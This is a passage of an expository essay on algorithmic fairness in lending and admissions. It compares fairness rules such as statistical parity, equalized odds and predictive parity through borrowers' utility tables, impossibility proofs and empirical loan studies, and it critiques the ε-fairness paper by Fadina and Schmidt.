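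One simulated bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it maximized profit by lending only to people with at least a 0.8 probability of repaying. At this bank, statistical parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity changed it by about the same amount as profit maximization did. The other simulated bank lost ten times as much on a default, which raised the threshold to about 0.91, and no rule lowered their average score. The stricter bank refuses more people who would benefit from a loan, so a rule can increase its lending by more before it does harm.

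The scores and repayment rates in these simulations are real, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and nobody observed borrowers under any of the rules. The results show that harm is possible with plausible numbers, but not how often it happens.

Liu and colleagues point out that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how many members of the disadvantaged group will repay. Suppose the 18 applicants to whom the fictional lender gives a 1/3 chance of repaying really have a 1/2 chance. Accepting them would then add 18 to group 2's total utility instead of subtracting 36, and the average would rise to 3.38.

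Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender who wants to help a disadvantaged group should aim directly to raise the group's average score as far as a fixed sacrifice of profit allows. The bank would lend down to the borrowers' break-even probability, or stop earlier if it reached the limit on sacrificed profit. In the running example, group 2 would get no additional loans under this policy. If the bank applied the policy to group 1, it would make the 32 loans in the middle zone, at a cost of 16 to itself.

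Loans in the middle zone may eventually benefit the lender too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, let the same applicants return with their new scores. Someone just below the lender's threshold but above her own break-even probability will, on average, come back with a better score. In a simulation with similar credit data, the most profitable cut-off for black applicants before anyone returned was a score of about 655. When applicants could return, lowering the cut-off to about 580 or below could reduce both the lender's losses and black applicants' rejection rate.

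However, a lender that tracks only its accuracy can miss the harm its decisions cause. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated an extreme case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. Accepting more black applicants made them less creditworthy, and the lender's accuracy improved because it was now right to reject more of them. The results may also change over a longer period. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated decisions and found that statistical parity harmed the *advantaged* group at first, but eventually left both groups better off.

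### When the lender is less cautious than the borrower

A lender can also be less cautious than its borrowers, particularly if it loses little on a default. Fadina and Schmidt describe a German mortgage, where the bank can recover most of its money by selling the house and the borrower still owes the rest. They value the borrower's outcome at 310,000 if she repays, 160,000 if she defaults and 190,000 if she rents instead. She gains 120,000 from a repaid mortgage and loses 30,000 from a default, so she breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.2. If the bank earned 20,000 on a repaid mortgage and lost only 2,000 on a default, it would lend to anyone whose repayment probability was above 2/22, or about 0.09. Applicants between 0.09 and 0.2 would then be in a fourth zone, where only the lender gains.

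Fadina and Schmidt draw a stronger conclusion from their figures, which I think is mistaken. They suppose the bank accepts 80% of two groups, and 95% of the accepted applicants repay in one group and 90% in the other. This leaves the second group worse off by 6,000 on average. They calculate that the bank could close the gap by *reducing* the second group's acceptance rate to 60%. But they keep the share of applicants who get a mortgage and repay it at 72%, which is impossible if only 60% get one. Even if the bank could reject exactly the 8% of applicants who would default, the group would gain only 2,400 on average. If 90% of those accepted still repaid, the acceptance rate would have to rise to about 86% to close the gap. A group can have more defaults than another and still benefit from more loans, if the additional borrowers' probability of repaying is above their break-even probability.

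A high interest rate can also create the fourth zone, because it makes a repaid loan better for the lender and worse for the borrower. If it raises v_AG from 2 to 6 and lowers u_AG from 10 to 6, the lender's threshold drops to 3/9, or 0.33, and the applicant's break-even probability rises to 8/14, or 0.57. A lender that maximizes its profit would then accept many applicants who can expect to be worse off with the loan.

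Being accepted for a payday loan in Britain in 2012 and 2013 may have made people worse off. The loans averaged £260 for 17 days, at annual rates of around 500%. In *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt compared first-time applicants just above the lenders' credit-score cut-offs with those just below. The two groups were nearly alike, so the loans probably caused the later differences between them. For two or three months, missed payments and similar problems were slightly less common among borrowers. After that, borrowers did worse for the rest of the year, and a larger share of their total debt, including debts to other lenders, went into default.

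Their other estimates suggest that the harm was smaller for people with better credit scores, as one would expect if those people were closer to or above their break-even probability. Gathergood and colleagues caution that a borrower in an emergency may need the money badly enough to make the loan worth the later trouble. Credit records show the trouble but not what the money was for.

### What the table may leave out

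These calculations depend on the numbers in the applicant's table, which may miss some of the value of acceptance. A student who drops out of college may still have learned something, and someone whose business fails may do better with the next one. Acceptance can also affect a person's standing by showing that an institution trusts her. Baumann and colleagues ask whether a loan might benefit someone who can't repay it. Changing the table for group 2 gives the following results.

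| Applicant's table | Break-even probability | Average at 50% acceptance | Average at 68% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 3.20 | 2.84 |
| Experience reduces the harm of default from −8 to −4 | 0.29 | 3.60 | 3.72 |
| Standing adds 3 to both accepted outcomes | 0.28 | 4.70 | 4.88 |
| Rejection costs 3 in either state | 0.28 | 1.70 | 1.88 |

With any of the three changes, statistical parity benefits group 2 instead of harming it. In the original table, the 18 additional borrowers lose an average of only 2 each, so they benefit overall if acceptance is worth just over 2 more, about a fifth of the value of a repaid loan. If only the value of a default changes, it has to be above −5.

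In the credit-score models too, whether acceptance makes a borrower worse off depends on what rejection does to her score. Liu and colleagues leave a rejected applicant's score unchanged, while Valdrighi and colleagues, in their main simulations, subtract 50 points. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, an accepted borrower's score falls on average when her probability of repaying is below 0.67. But if rejection subtracts 50 points, acceptance lowers her score more than rejection would, on average, only when that probability is below 100/225, or about 0.44.

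The freedom to take a risk is harder to put in a table, because the applicant gains an offer that she can decline. If the 18 additional applicants in group 2 knew whether they would repay, only the six who would repay would take the loan, and the group's average would rise to 3.80. If they know no more than the lender and all accept, it falls to 2.84. Economists disagree about how far to trust borrowers' choices. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) explains that standard theory implies that people borrow only when they expect to benefit, while behavioural research suggests that biases can lead them to borrow too much.

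Karlan and Zinman tested this with a South African lender that charged 200% a year for four-month loans. Its staff identified applicants they had narrowly rejected, and a computer randomly chose some of them to approve after all. Six to twelve months later, the chosen applicants were 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to have a job and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger at home, though they were also under more stress. The staff made loans to only 53% of the chosen applicants, so the effects on actual borrowers were probably about twice as large as these differences. Many borrowers had used the money for things like transport, which may have helped them keep their jobs.

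These applicants were apparently above their break-even probability, even at that interest rate. The loans also seem to have been profitable, so the lender had probably set its own threshold too high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that loans help people who will probably default. About one in five of the lender's new borrowers defaulted, compared with two-thirds of the 18 in group 2.

After 15 to 27 months, the chosen applicants were more likely to have a credit score, but the loans had no effect on the score itself. The measure used by Liu and colleagues would therefore have shown no benefit, even though the loans helped applicants through work and food. Karlan and Zinman also found that the loans had essentially no effect on where people said they stood in their community. For small, expensive loans like these, there is little sign of the extra standing that would justify adding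 3 to both accepted outcomes.

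## How does a utility gap relate to familiar fairness rules?

Statistical parity can make group 2 worse off because it counts every loan as a benefit, even one that ends in default. This is equivalent to using a utility table with one value for acceptance and another for rejection. Baumann and colleagues prove that the other familiar rules also require two groups to have the same expected utility. The rules differ in what counts as utility and whose utility they compare.

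### The average over four outcomes

A group's expected utility is a sum with one term for each outcome:

(share accept-good) × u_AG + (share accept-bad) × u_AB + (share reject-good) × u_RG + (share reject-bad) × u_RB.

In the running example, the shares are 64%, 4%, 16% and 16% in group 1, and 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% in group 2. If the two groups had the same shares, they would have the same average under any table that applied to both. Fadina and Schmidt point out that only three of the shares need to match, since the four add up to 100%. But the lender can't make the shares match here, because accept-good and reject-good always add up to the base rate, which differs between the groups.

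It helps to separate the base rate from the lender's decisions. Let r be the group's base rate, a the acceptance rate among its good applicants and b the acceptance rate among its bad ones. The sum becomes

r × [a × u_AG + (1 − a) × u_RG] + (1 − r) × [b × u_AB + (1 − b) × u_RB].

The first bracket is the average utility of the good applicants and the second is that of the bad ones. Since equalized odds holds in the example, the brackets equal 8 and −1.6 in both groups. The utility gap is the difference in base rates times the difference between the brackets: (0.8 − 0.5) × (8 + 1.6) = 2.88.

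Fadina and Schmidt prove that equalized odds removes the utility gap when the base rates are equal. They also assume that u_AB equals u_RG, but this assumption is unnecessary because equalized odds and equal base rates make all four shares match.

Adding statistical parity to equalized odds doesn't close the gap either. Suppose the lender gave loans by lottery to 60% of each group. Both rules would hold, since the lottery ignores group and state. If everyone got a loan, average utility would be 6.4 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, so when 60% get one, the averages are 3.84 and 0.60. The gap is 3.24, larger than before.

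*From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes a lottery as the second-best form of equal treatment when there isn't enough of a good for everyone. The alternative is to equalize how people end up. This is harder because someone has to define the relevant outcome, estimate how the good affects it and choose a measure of inequality.

### Each rule as a demand for equal utility

Baumann and colleagues translate a fairness rule by specifying a utility table, the groups, which people within each group count as having the same claim to utility, and a pattern that the groups' average utilities should follow. The pattern is equality for all the familiar rules, and the table below gives the other three specifications. It includes false omission rate parity, which requires the share of rejected people who are in the good state to be the same in each group.

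| Rule | People compared | Condition on the utilities | Simplest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone | u_AG = u_AB and u_RG = u_RB, with acceptance and rejection worth different amounts | Acceptance 1, rejection 0 |
| Equal opportunity | The good | u_AG ≠ u_RG | Accept-good 1, reject-good 0 |
| Equalized odds | The good and, separately, the bad | u_AG ≠ u_RG and u_AB ≠ u_RB | Acceptance 1, rejection 0 |
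| Predictive parity | The accepted | u_AG ≠ u_AB | Accept-good 1, accept-bad 0 |
| False omission rate parity | The rejected | u_RG ≠ u_RB | Reject-good 1, reject-bad 0 |

In every case, the utilities that enter the comparison must also be the same for both groups.

The proof for statistical parity is short. Let acceptance be worth u_A and rejection u_R, whatever the person's state. If the lender accepts a share q of a group, the group's average utility is

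q × u_A + (1 − q) × u_R = u_R + q × (u_A − u_R).

Only q can differ between the groups. Since u_A and u_R are not equal, the averages are equal exactly when the acceptance rates are.

For equal opportunity, consider only the good applicants. Each of them receives either u_AG or u_RG, so their average is

u_RG + a × (u_AG − u_RG).

The groups have equal average utility exactly when a is the same in both. u_AB and u_RB don't affect this, because nobody in this comparison is in the bad state.

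The remaining proofs follow the same steps. For example, the average utility among accepted applicants is u_AB + s × (u_AG − u_AB), where s is the share who are good, so two groups have equal averages only if they have equal values of s. In each case the utility gap is the difference in rates multiplied by the difference between two utilities, so a small difference in rates can still produce a large gap if the two utilities are far apart.

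The "≠" conditions are needed because a rate doesn't affect the average utility when the two utilities are equal. In the running table, both kinds of rejected applicant have a utility of 0, so the average for rejected applicants is the same in both groups. Yet false omission rate parity fails by a wide margin, since half of those rejected in group 1 would have repaid, compared with only a fifth of those rejected in group 2.

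### What the rules take for granted

Statistical parity treats a loan as worth the same to a borrower who defaults as to one who repays. A regulator who imposes the rule may sincerely want to equalize welfare, but has to work with assumed utilities that only approximate the real ones. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) makes this point and shows that a mismatch between the two can make a fairness rule harm the disadvantaged group. In the running example, raising group 2's acceptance rate from 50% to 68% adds 0.18 to its average utility if every loan is worth 1, but subtracts 0.36 under the applicants' own utility table.

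Equal opportunity does not take defaulters into account. If a default ruined the borrower, so that u_AB were −80 instead of −8, group 1's average utility would fall to 3.20 and group 2's to −4.00. Group 2 would then be better off if the lender made no loans, yet the lender would accept the same people and equal opportunity would still hold.

Equalized odds would hold too. It does compare defaulters across the groups, but it takes no account of how many there are.

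One argument for leaving base rates out draws on *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018), which mapped fairness rules to economists' theories of equality of opportunity before Baumann and colleagues did. The paper distinguishes the utility that a person's effort merits from the advantage or disadvantage that a prediction creates, mainly through its errors. In this framework, people with the same true label should have the same prospect of this advantage, and a perfect predictor would create none. If repaying a loan reflects effort, the difference in base rates isn't unfairness on the lender's part. The argument is much weaker if people in group 2 default more often because they have less family money to fall back on.

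Predictive parity compares only accepted applicants, and it fails in the example. The lender could satisfy it by accepting all 100 applicants in group 1 while still accepting 50 in group 2. In both groups, 80% of accepted applicants would then repay, and the average utility of those accepted would be 6.4. But half of group 2 would have no loan, and the gap in average utility between the groups, counting rejected applicants, would grow to 3.20.

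These translations also all assume that an outcome is worth the same in both groups. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people with the same resources can differ in what they can do with them. If a repaid loan were worth 15 in group 2, perhaps because its members have few other sources of credit, equal opportunity would still hold, but good applicants there would average 12, compared with 8 in group 1.

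None of the conditions requires acceptance to be good for people, either. The proof for statistical parity still holds if a loan is worth −1 to everyone, and the rule then ensures that the two groups are harmed equally.

### Why the rules conflict

The dispute over COMPAS prompted several proofs that fairness rules are incompatible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an equation that follows directly from the definitions of the rates. In a group with base rate r, the lender accepts a share r × a who are good and a share (1 − r) × b who are bad. If s is the share of good cases among those accepted, then (1 − s)/s is the number of bad cases per good one, and

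b = r/(1 − r) × (1 − s)/s × a.

Suppose predictive parity holds, so that s is the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, b/a must differ too, so the groups can't have equal values of both a and b, as equalized odds requires. The only exceptions are when the lender accepts no bad applicants or no good ones.

Chouldechova applied this equation to 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended. In her version, flagged defendants correspond to accepted applicants, and reoffending corresponds to the good state. The COMPAS program approximately satisfied predictive parity at most of the cut-offs for "high risk". At any such cut-off, the equation implies that the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, divided by the share of reoffenders correctly flagged, must be about 1.6 times as high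 for black defendants as for white ones. The unequal error rates that ProPublica found therefore followed from predictive parity and the difference in reoffending rates, and choosing another cut-off with predictive parity would not have removed the imbalance.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

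- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% are in the good state, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the good: good people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the bad: bad people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let y be the average score of the good and x the average score of the bad. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so r = r × y + (1 − r) × x, which rearranges to

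x = r/(1 − r) × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, this can be true only when y = 1 and x = 0, so every good person scores 1 and every bad person scores 0.

The fictional lender's success probabilities are calibrated, so they can't be balanced across the two groups. Good applicants average 0.85 in group 1 and 0.69 in group 2, while bad applicants average 0.59 and 0.31. The probabilities are unbalanced even though the lender's decisions satisfy equalized odds.

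Baumann and colleagues' translation helps explain these results. The running table meets the conditions for equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, so the same utilities can be used for all three rules, which differ only in which people they compare.

| People compared | Average, group 1 | Average, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| The bad | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
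| The accepted | 8.94 | 6.40 | 2.54 |
| Everyone | 6.08 | 3.20 | 2.88 |

These numbers are consistent because a group with a higher base rate has a larger share of good people, both among those accepted and among all its members, even if good people fare equally well in both groups. Statistical parity also compares everyone, but it conflicts with equality in the last row for a different reason, which is that it assigns a different value to a default.

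Translating fairness rules into utilities doesn't remove the conflict between them. Better measurement of what loans are worth can show whether statistical parity uses the right utilities, but not whether to compare good applicants or accepted ones. Someone who thinks both comparisons matter still has to give one up. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this applies to human judges as much as to software.

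Requiring equal average utility for everyone only adds another rule to the conflict. Group 2's average is already at the peak of its outcome curve, so the lender could equalize the averages only by rejecting about 32 of the 68 people it now accepts in group 1. It would then accept about 42% of the good applicants in that group, compared with 80% in group 2, which would violate equal opportunity.

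*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) generalizes the older results. It covers statistical parity and equalized odds, each applied to the whole range of scores, and the requirement that a given score mean the same in both groups. When base rates differ, a score can satisfy two of these only if it is perfect or carries no information about a person's state, as in the lottery. The paper also proves that no finite checklist of rules can certify a decision system as fair. If the groups' recorded features differ at all, some comparison of averages outside the checklist will be unequal, even when the base rates are the same.

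This second result depends on counting any difference between the groups as potential unfairness, and many differences are trivial. The utility view gives a reason to ignore most of them, because a comparison matters only if it concerns something of worth to people. When everyone has the same four utilities, there are few things to check, because the averages depend only on the four shares. There are more if the value of a loan also depends on, for example, the applicant's savings or number of children.

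### Total utility or added utility?

Suppose people who would repay a loan also tend to do better in life whether or not they get one, and this is worth 5 to them. The value of accept-good then rises from 10 to 15, and the value of reject-good rises from 0 to 5. The break-even probability stays at 0.44 and the lender's threshold stays at 0.6, so nobody has a reason to decide differently, as with the similar change to the lender's table earlier.

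But the utility gap grows from 2.88 to 4.38, because the extra 5 goes to 80% of group 1 and only 50% of group 2. In general, adding an amount to both good-state cells changes the gap by that amount times the difference in base rates.

This is easy to miss because computer scientists routinely make such changes to simplify their tables. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, explain how to convert any table into one that gives both correct decisions a value of zero and leads to the same choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) includes a proof showing that this conversion removes the average utility that perfect decisions would produce, which depends on the base rate. For a single population, this amount is a harmless constant, but in the running example it is 8 for group 1 and 5 for group 2, and removing it reverses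 the sign of the gap.

| What the utilities measure | u_AG | u_AB | u_RG | u_RB | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a loan adds, compared with rejection | 10 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 6.08 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Total wellbeing, with 5 extra for the good | 15 | −8 | 5 | 0 | 10.08 | 5.70 | 4.38 |
| Loss from wrong decisions | 0 | −8 | −10 | 0 | −1.92 | −1.80 | −0.12 |

All three rows describe the same loans to the same people. By the last measure, group 1 is slightly worse off, because the lender wrongly rejects more of its members. Subtracting 9.6 from the good-state cells of the original table would reduce the gap to zero. So a claim that one group is 2.88 better off means little without an explanation of what the utilities measure.

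Equal opportunity and equalized odds don't have this problem. They compare good people with good people, and adding 5 to everyone in the comparison can't create a gap. Changes in the gap are also safe to compare. When the lender raises group 2's acceptance rate to 68%, the gap rises by 0.36 in every row, to 3.24, 4.74 and 0.24. The choice of measure does determine where zero lies, and so whether the groups count as equal.

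The choice between added and total utility depends partly on whose decisions are being judged. A private lender can reasonably say that it didn't create the extra 5 and should answer only for what its decisions add. An agency set up to reduce inequality has less reason to consider only added utility. To equalize total utility in the example, its decisions would have to add 1.5 more, on average, for members of group 2 than for members of group 1.

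Health economists have studied the same choice. Tsuchiya and Dolan (2009), in *Equality of what in health?*, distinguish outcome egalitarians, who want people to end up equal, from gain egalitarians, who want them to benefit equally. No policy can satisfy both unless people start out equal. Tsuchiya and Dolan suspect that the same person may take either view depending on the case. For example, fairness may require larger rations for the hungriest in a commune where some members are close to starving, but equal rations in an affluent one.

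They tested this on residents of Sheffield, England, and received 123 usable responses. One question described two groups with life expectancies of 73 and 78 years and asked people to rank health programmes. The options included two extra years for both groups, three for the worse-off group and one for the other, and four for the worse-off group alone. Fewer than one in ten respondents ranked these options as a gain egalitarian would when the groups were social classes, but over a third did when the same figures described men and women. People seem more willing to accept equal gains if they don't regard the existing inequality as unjust.

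The sample was small, and only 13% of those invited agreed to take part. A Dutch survey, *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, provides contrary evidence on social class, since its respondents generally preferred health gains to be equal across income groups.

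## Can nearly equal rates hide a large utility gap?

Two groups with the same share of each of the four outcomes have the same average utility. Real groups never match exactly, and anyone who checks a lender usually sees only a sample of its decisions, so a fairness rule needs a tolerance. In *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper with the mortgage example, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) warned that a decision system can stay within a tiny tolerance and still be extremely unfair in utility. Their proof is correct, but it relies on enormous utilities. Once the utilities are fixed, small differences in the outcome shares can produce only a small utility gap. Equal acceptance rates alone give much weaker protection against a large gap.

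### Tolerances

The Greek letter ε (epsilon) is the usual mathematical symbol for a small number. Fadina and Schmidt call a decision rule ε-fair if the distance between the two groups' outcome shares is at most ε, and they leave open how to measure the distance. They credit the idea to Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, whose tolerance works differently. It applies to a single rate, such as the acceptance rate, and takes the size of the group into account:

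(group's share of all applicants) × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ tolerance.

The fictional lender accepts 118 of its 200 applicants, or 59%. Each group makes up half of the applicants and has an acceptance rate 9 points from the overall rate, so the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender passes, although its two acceptance rates are 18 points apart. Even with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of applicants could have an acceptance rate 20 points below the overall rate. Kearns and colleagues allow larger gaps for smaller groups because nobody can estimate rates accurately in very small groups.

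They were mainly worried about another way equal rates can mislead. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of black and white applicants, half of each race are women, and it accepts only black men and white women. It then accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, but every black man and no black women. Average utilities can mislead in the same way. If every applicant had a 1/2 probability of success, a loan would be worth 1 on average under the utilities of the running example. Each race and each sex would average 0.5, while black men would average 1 and black women 0. So anyone who compares utilities still has to choose the right groups to compare.

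### The gap as a sum of products

Fadina and Schmidt call one group standard and the other protected, and subtract the protected group's average utility from the standard group's. A positive difference is a disadvantage for the protected group, and their definition counts it as unfair only if it exceeds a tolerance, τ (tau), measured in utility. A negative difference never counts as unfair. With group 1 as the standard group, the fictional lender's difference of 2.88 would be acceptable if τ were 3 but not if it were 1.

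Their formula for the difference starts from the average over the four outcomes. Everyone the lender accepts is either good or bad, so the accept-bad share is the acceptance rate minus the accept-good share. In the same way, the reject-good share is the rejection rate minus the reject-bad share. Substituting these and collecting terms gives a group's average utility as

(share accept-good) × (u_AG − u_AB) + (share reject-bad) × (u_RB − u_RG) + (acceptance rate) × (u_AB − u_RG) + u_RG.

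The final u_RG is the same for both groups, so it cancels when we subtract one average from the other. This leaves a sum of three products, each a difference in shares times a difference in utilities. The products for the fictional lender are as follows.

| Share | Group 1 minus group 2 | Utility difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-good | 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24 | u_AG − u_AB = 18 | 4.32 |
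| Reject-bad | 0.16 − 0.40 = −0.24 | u_RB − u_RG = 0 | 0 |
| Accepted | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 | u_AB − u_RG = −8 | −1.44 |

The products add up to 2.88. Statistical parity would make the product for acceptance zero, but it places no limit on the other two.

### How a tiny difference can produce a huge gap

Suppose the accept-good share is 0.001 higher in the standard group. Setting u_AG to 1,000,000 and the other three utilities to 0 gives a utility gap of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Fadina and Schmidt prove that the same method can produce a gap of any size K from any difference in the accept-good or reject-bad shares, however small. They describe the result as showing that ε-fairness can be "maximally unfair".

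The utilities this result needs are mathematically possible, but they may not describe any real decision. For example, if the *protected* group had the higher accept-good share, the method would require u_AG to be very negative, meaning that repaying a loan would badly harm the borrower.

The size of the gap also means little by itself, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. A gap is large only relative to something else, such as the value of a repaid loan. In the proof, the gap of 1,000 is a thousandth of the value of accept-good, and it would still be a thousandth if K were a billion.

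The proof does give a reason not to use the same tolerance for differences in rates in every setting. A hospital and a lender could have equally small differences in their rates but very unequal differences in welfare, because one extra death per thousand patients may matter far more than one extra late payment per thousand borrowers.

### A limit on the gap

When the utilities are known at least roughly, the formula also limits the gap. If none of the three share differences is larger than ε and none of the three utility differences is larger than K, ignoring signs, each product is at most ε × K. The gap is therefore at most

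3 × ε × K.

For the fictional lender, ε is 0.24 and K is 18, so the limit is 12.96. This is 4.5 times the actual gap, because one product is zero and another is negative. If the shares differed by no more than 0.01, the limit would be 0.54, about a twentieth of the value of a repaid loan, so with these utilities, nearly equal shares could not occur with a large utility gap.

A regulator could also work backwards from the largest disadvantage it is willing to allow. To keep the fictional lender's gap below 0.5, it would be enough to keep each of the three share differences below 0.5 / (3 × 18), or about 0.9 percentage points. But the regulator would have to check all three, because groups with similar acceptance rates can still default at different rates.

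In the running example, a different calculation gives a tighter limit on the utility gap. Group 1's share of people in accept-good is 24 percentage points higher than group 2's, and its share in reject-good is 6 points higher. Making the two groups' outcome shares match would therefore require moving 30% of one group's members to a different outcome. Each move changes a person's utility by at most 18, the difference between a repaid loan and a default, so the gap is at most 0.3 × 18 = 5.4.

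### When rates are enough

Fadina and Schmidt look for familiar rules that guarantee no utility gap. One, described in the previous section, is equalized odds with equal base rates. They also assume that u_AB equals u_RG, which removes the product for acceptance from the formula. This assumption is unnecessary because the acceptance rates are equal, so that product is already zero.

They expect this result to apply rarely, because nobody can control base rates. They are more hopeful about a result that combines predictive parity with false omission rate parity, so that the same share of accepted people, and the same share of rejected people, are good in both groups. If the acceptance rates are also equal, there is no gap. If they differ by at most ε, the gap is at most

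(1 + 2Γ) × ε × K,

where Γ (gamma) is the share of accepted people who are good or the share of rejected people who are bad, whichever is larger.

Under these two rules, accepted people have the same average utility in both groups, and so do rejected people. The gap therefore exactly equals the difference in acceptance rates times the difference between those two averages. Suppose 80% of accepted applicants would repay and 70% of rejected ones would default, in both groups. With the running utilities, accepted applicants average 6.4 and rejected ones 0, so a 5-point difference in acceptance rates produces a gap of 0.32. The limit from the formula is 2.6 × 0.05 × 18 = 2.34, about seven times as large.

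Like the result about equalized odds, the hopeful result also requires the groups to have equal base rates. A group's base rate depends only on its acceptance rate, the share of good people among those accepted and the share among those rejected, so if all three match across groups, the base rates match too.

### College admission

In the main example, a college admits 80% of each group. Of the admitted students, 90% finish in the standard group and 70% in the protected group. A completed degree is worth $170,000 and every other outcome is worth 0. So 72% of the standard group's applicants earn a degree but only 56% of the protected group's do, and the utility gap is 0.16 × $170,000 = $27,200 per applicant.

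Statistical parity holds exactly here, so this is a good example of what equal acceptance rates can hide. The accept-good shares differ by 16 points, so it isn't an example of ε-fairness with a tiny ε.

Fadina and Schmidt ask whether the college could close the gap by admitting more of the protected group. It can't, because it would have to admit 0.8 × 0.9/0.7, or about 103%, of them. They also consider a college with 1,000 places, 1,000 applicants from the standard group and 250 from the protected group. This college can close the gap, since admitting more people from one group leaves fewer places for the other. In another version, students who drop out owe $60,000, so u_AB is −60,000.

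| Policy | Standard group admitted | Protected group admitted | Gap without debt | Gap with debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 80% | 80% | $27,200 | $36,800 |
| Everyone in the protected group | 80% | 100% | $3,400 | $16,600 |
| Fixed number of places | 75.7% | 97.3% | 0 | about $13,000 |

With equal rates, debt increases the gap by about 35%, because the difference in value between finishing and dropping out grows from $170,000 to $230,000. Debt also makes extra admissions less useful, since 30% of the additional students end up in debt. With a fixed number of places, the college couldn't close this larger gap even by admitting all 250 applicants from the protected group. Closing the smaller gap without debt would reduce the number of graduates by about nine, from 860 to 851, and the standard group would bear the loss.

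The paper concludes from its numbers that the college has to improve completion rates in the protected group. If the college keeps admitting 80% of each group, completion in the protected group has to rise from 70% to 90%. If it admits everyone in that group and nobody takes on debt, a completion rate of 72% is enough.

The case for their remedy is probably stronger than these calculations suggest. The calculations keep the protected group's completion rate at 70% no matter how many of its students the college admits. If the college already picks the most promising applicants, the next ones would be less likely to finish, so extra admissions would narrow the gap by less than calculated.

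Fadina and Schmidt attribute the difference to worse predictions for the protected group, perhaps from a lack of data. But a college that admits everyone in a group makes no use of predictions about them. If only 70% of them finish, the cause must be something else, such as their schooling, their finances or the support they get. Better data would help the college choose among applicants, but it wouldn't help admitted students finish.

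The dollar figures are doubtful. Fadina and Schmidt get the $170,000 by subtracting the lifetime earnings of high school graduates (about $1,420,000) from those of people with "some college" (about $1,590,000), citing a study by the economist Douglas Webber. The working paper for that study, *Are College Costs Worth it?* (Webber 2015), uses "some college" for people who went to college but have no four-year degree. The $170,000 therefore appears to measure the benefit of college to people who didn't finish a four-year degree.

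Webber also gives reason to doubt that dropping out leaves students worse off than rejection. After a correction for ability and a deduction for high college costs, the median person with some college still earns about $103,000 more over a lifetime than the median high school graduate. The $60,000 debt is also a high-cost scenario, roughly the 90th percentile of student debt, while the average graduate with loans owed $29,400. With that average debt, the gap at equal admission rates would be about $31,900. Equal admission rates can still hide unequal benefits, but $27,200 is not a reliable estimate for real students.

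### Merging the two kinds of rejection

A college rarely learns whether the people it rejected would have finished. Fadina and Schmidt therefore offer a reduced setting, in which reject-good and reject-bad become a single outcome with utility u_R. A group's average utility is then

(share accept-good) × (u_AG − u_AB) + (acceptance rate) × (u_AB − u_R) + u_R.

Everything in this formula except the utilities can come from the college's own records. The limit on the gap also falls to 2 × ε × K, because there are only two products.

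Merging the outcomes doesn't distort the gap in the running example, where both kinds of rejection are worth 0, but it can when their values differ. In the previous section's version, where good applicants get 5 more utility with or without a loan, the gap was 4.38. Half of those rejected in group 1 are good and a fifth in group 2 are, so rejected people average 2.5 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. If we replaced both averages with the overall average of about 1.59, the gap would shrink to 3.79.

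The reduced setting also makes it fairly easy to allow for errors in the estimated shares. If the college's figures of 72% and 56% for applicants who get a degree could each be wrong by 2 points, the difference is between 12 and 20 points, and the gap is between $20,400 and $34,000. Fadina and Schmidt give a general formula for the upper limit, which combines the highest plausible shares in the standard group with the lowest in the protected group. But they assume that accept-bad is at least as good as rejection, which is false in their own examples with student debt and mortgages. When accept-bad is worse than rejection, the worst case for the protected group combines the *highest* plausible acceptance rate with the lowest plausible accept-good share.

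### Mortgages

The mortgage example discussed earlier uses the reduced setting with invented figures. A buyer has savings of 90,000 and borrows 210,000 for a house that costs 300,000. The three utilities describe the applicant's position ten years later:

- Repaid: the house is worth 400,000, and subtracting the initial savings leaves 310,000.
- Default: the house sells for between 200,000 and 300,000, or 250,000 on average, and subtracting the savings leaves 160,000.
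- Rejected: the applicant earns 200,000, still has the savings of 90,000 and pays 100,000 in rent, which makes 190,000.

When the bank accepts 80% of each group, the accept-good shares are 76% and 72%, so the gap of 6,000 is 0.04 × 150,000.

Under the remedy criticized earlier, the bank would lower the protected group's acceptance rate to 60%. If 90% of that group's borrowers still repaid, the reduced formula gives a gap of

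150,000 × (0.76 − 0.54) − 30,000 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 27,000.

The proposed remedy would then make the gap more than four times as large.

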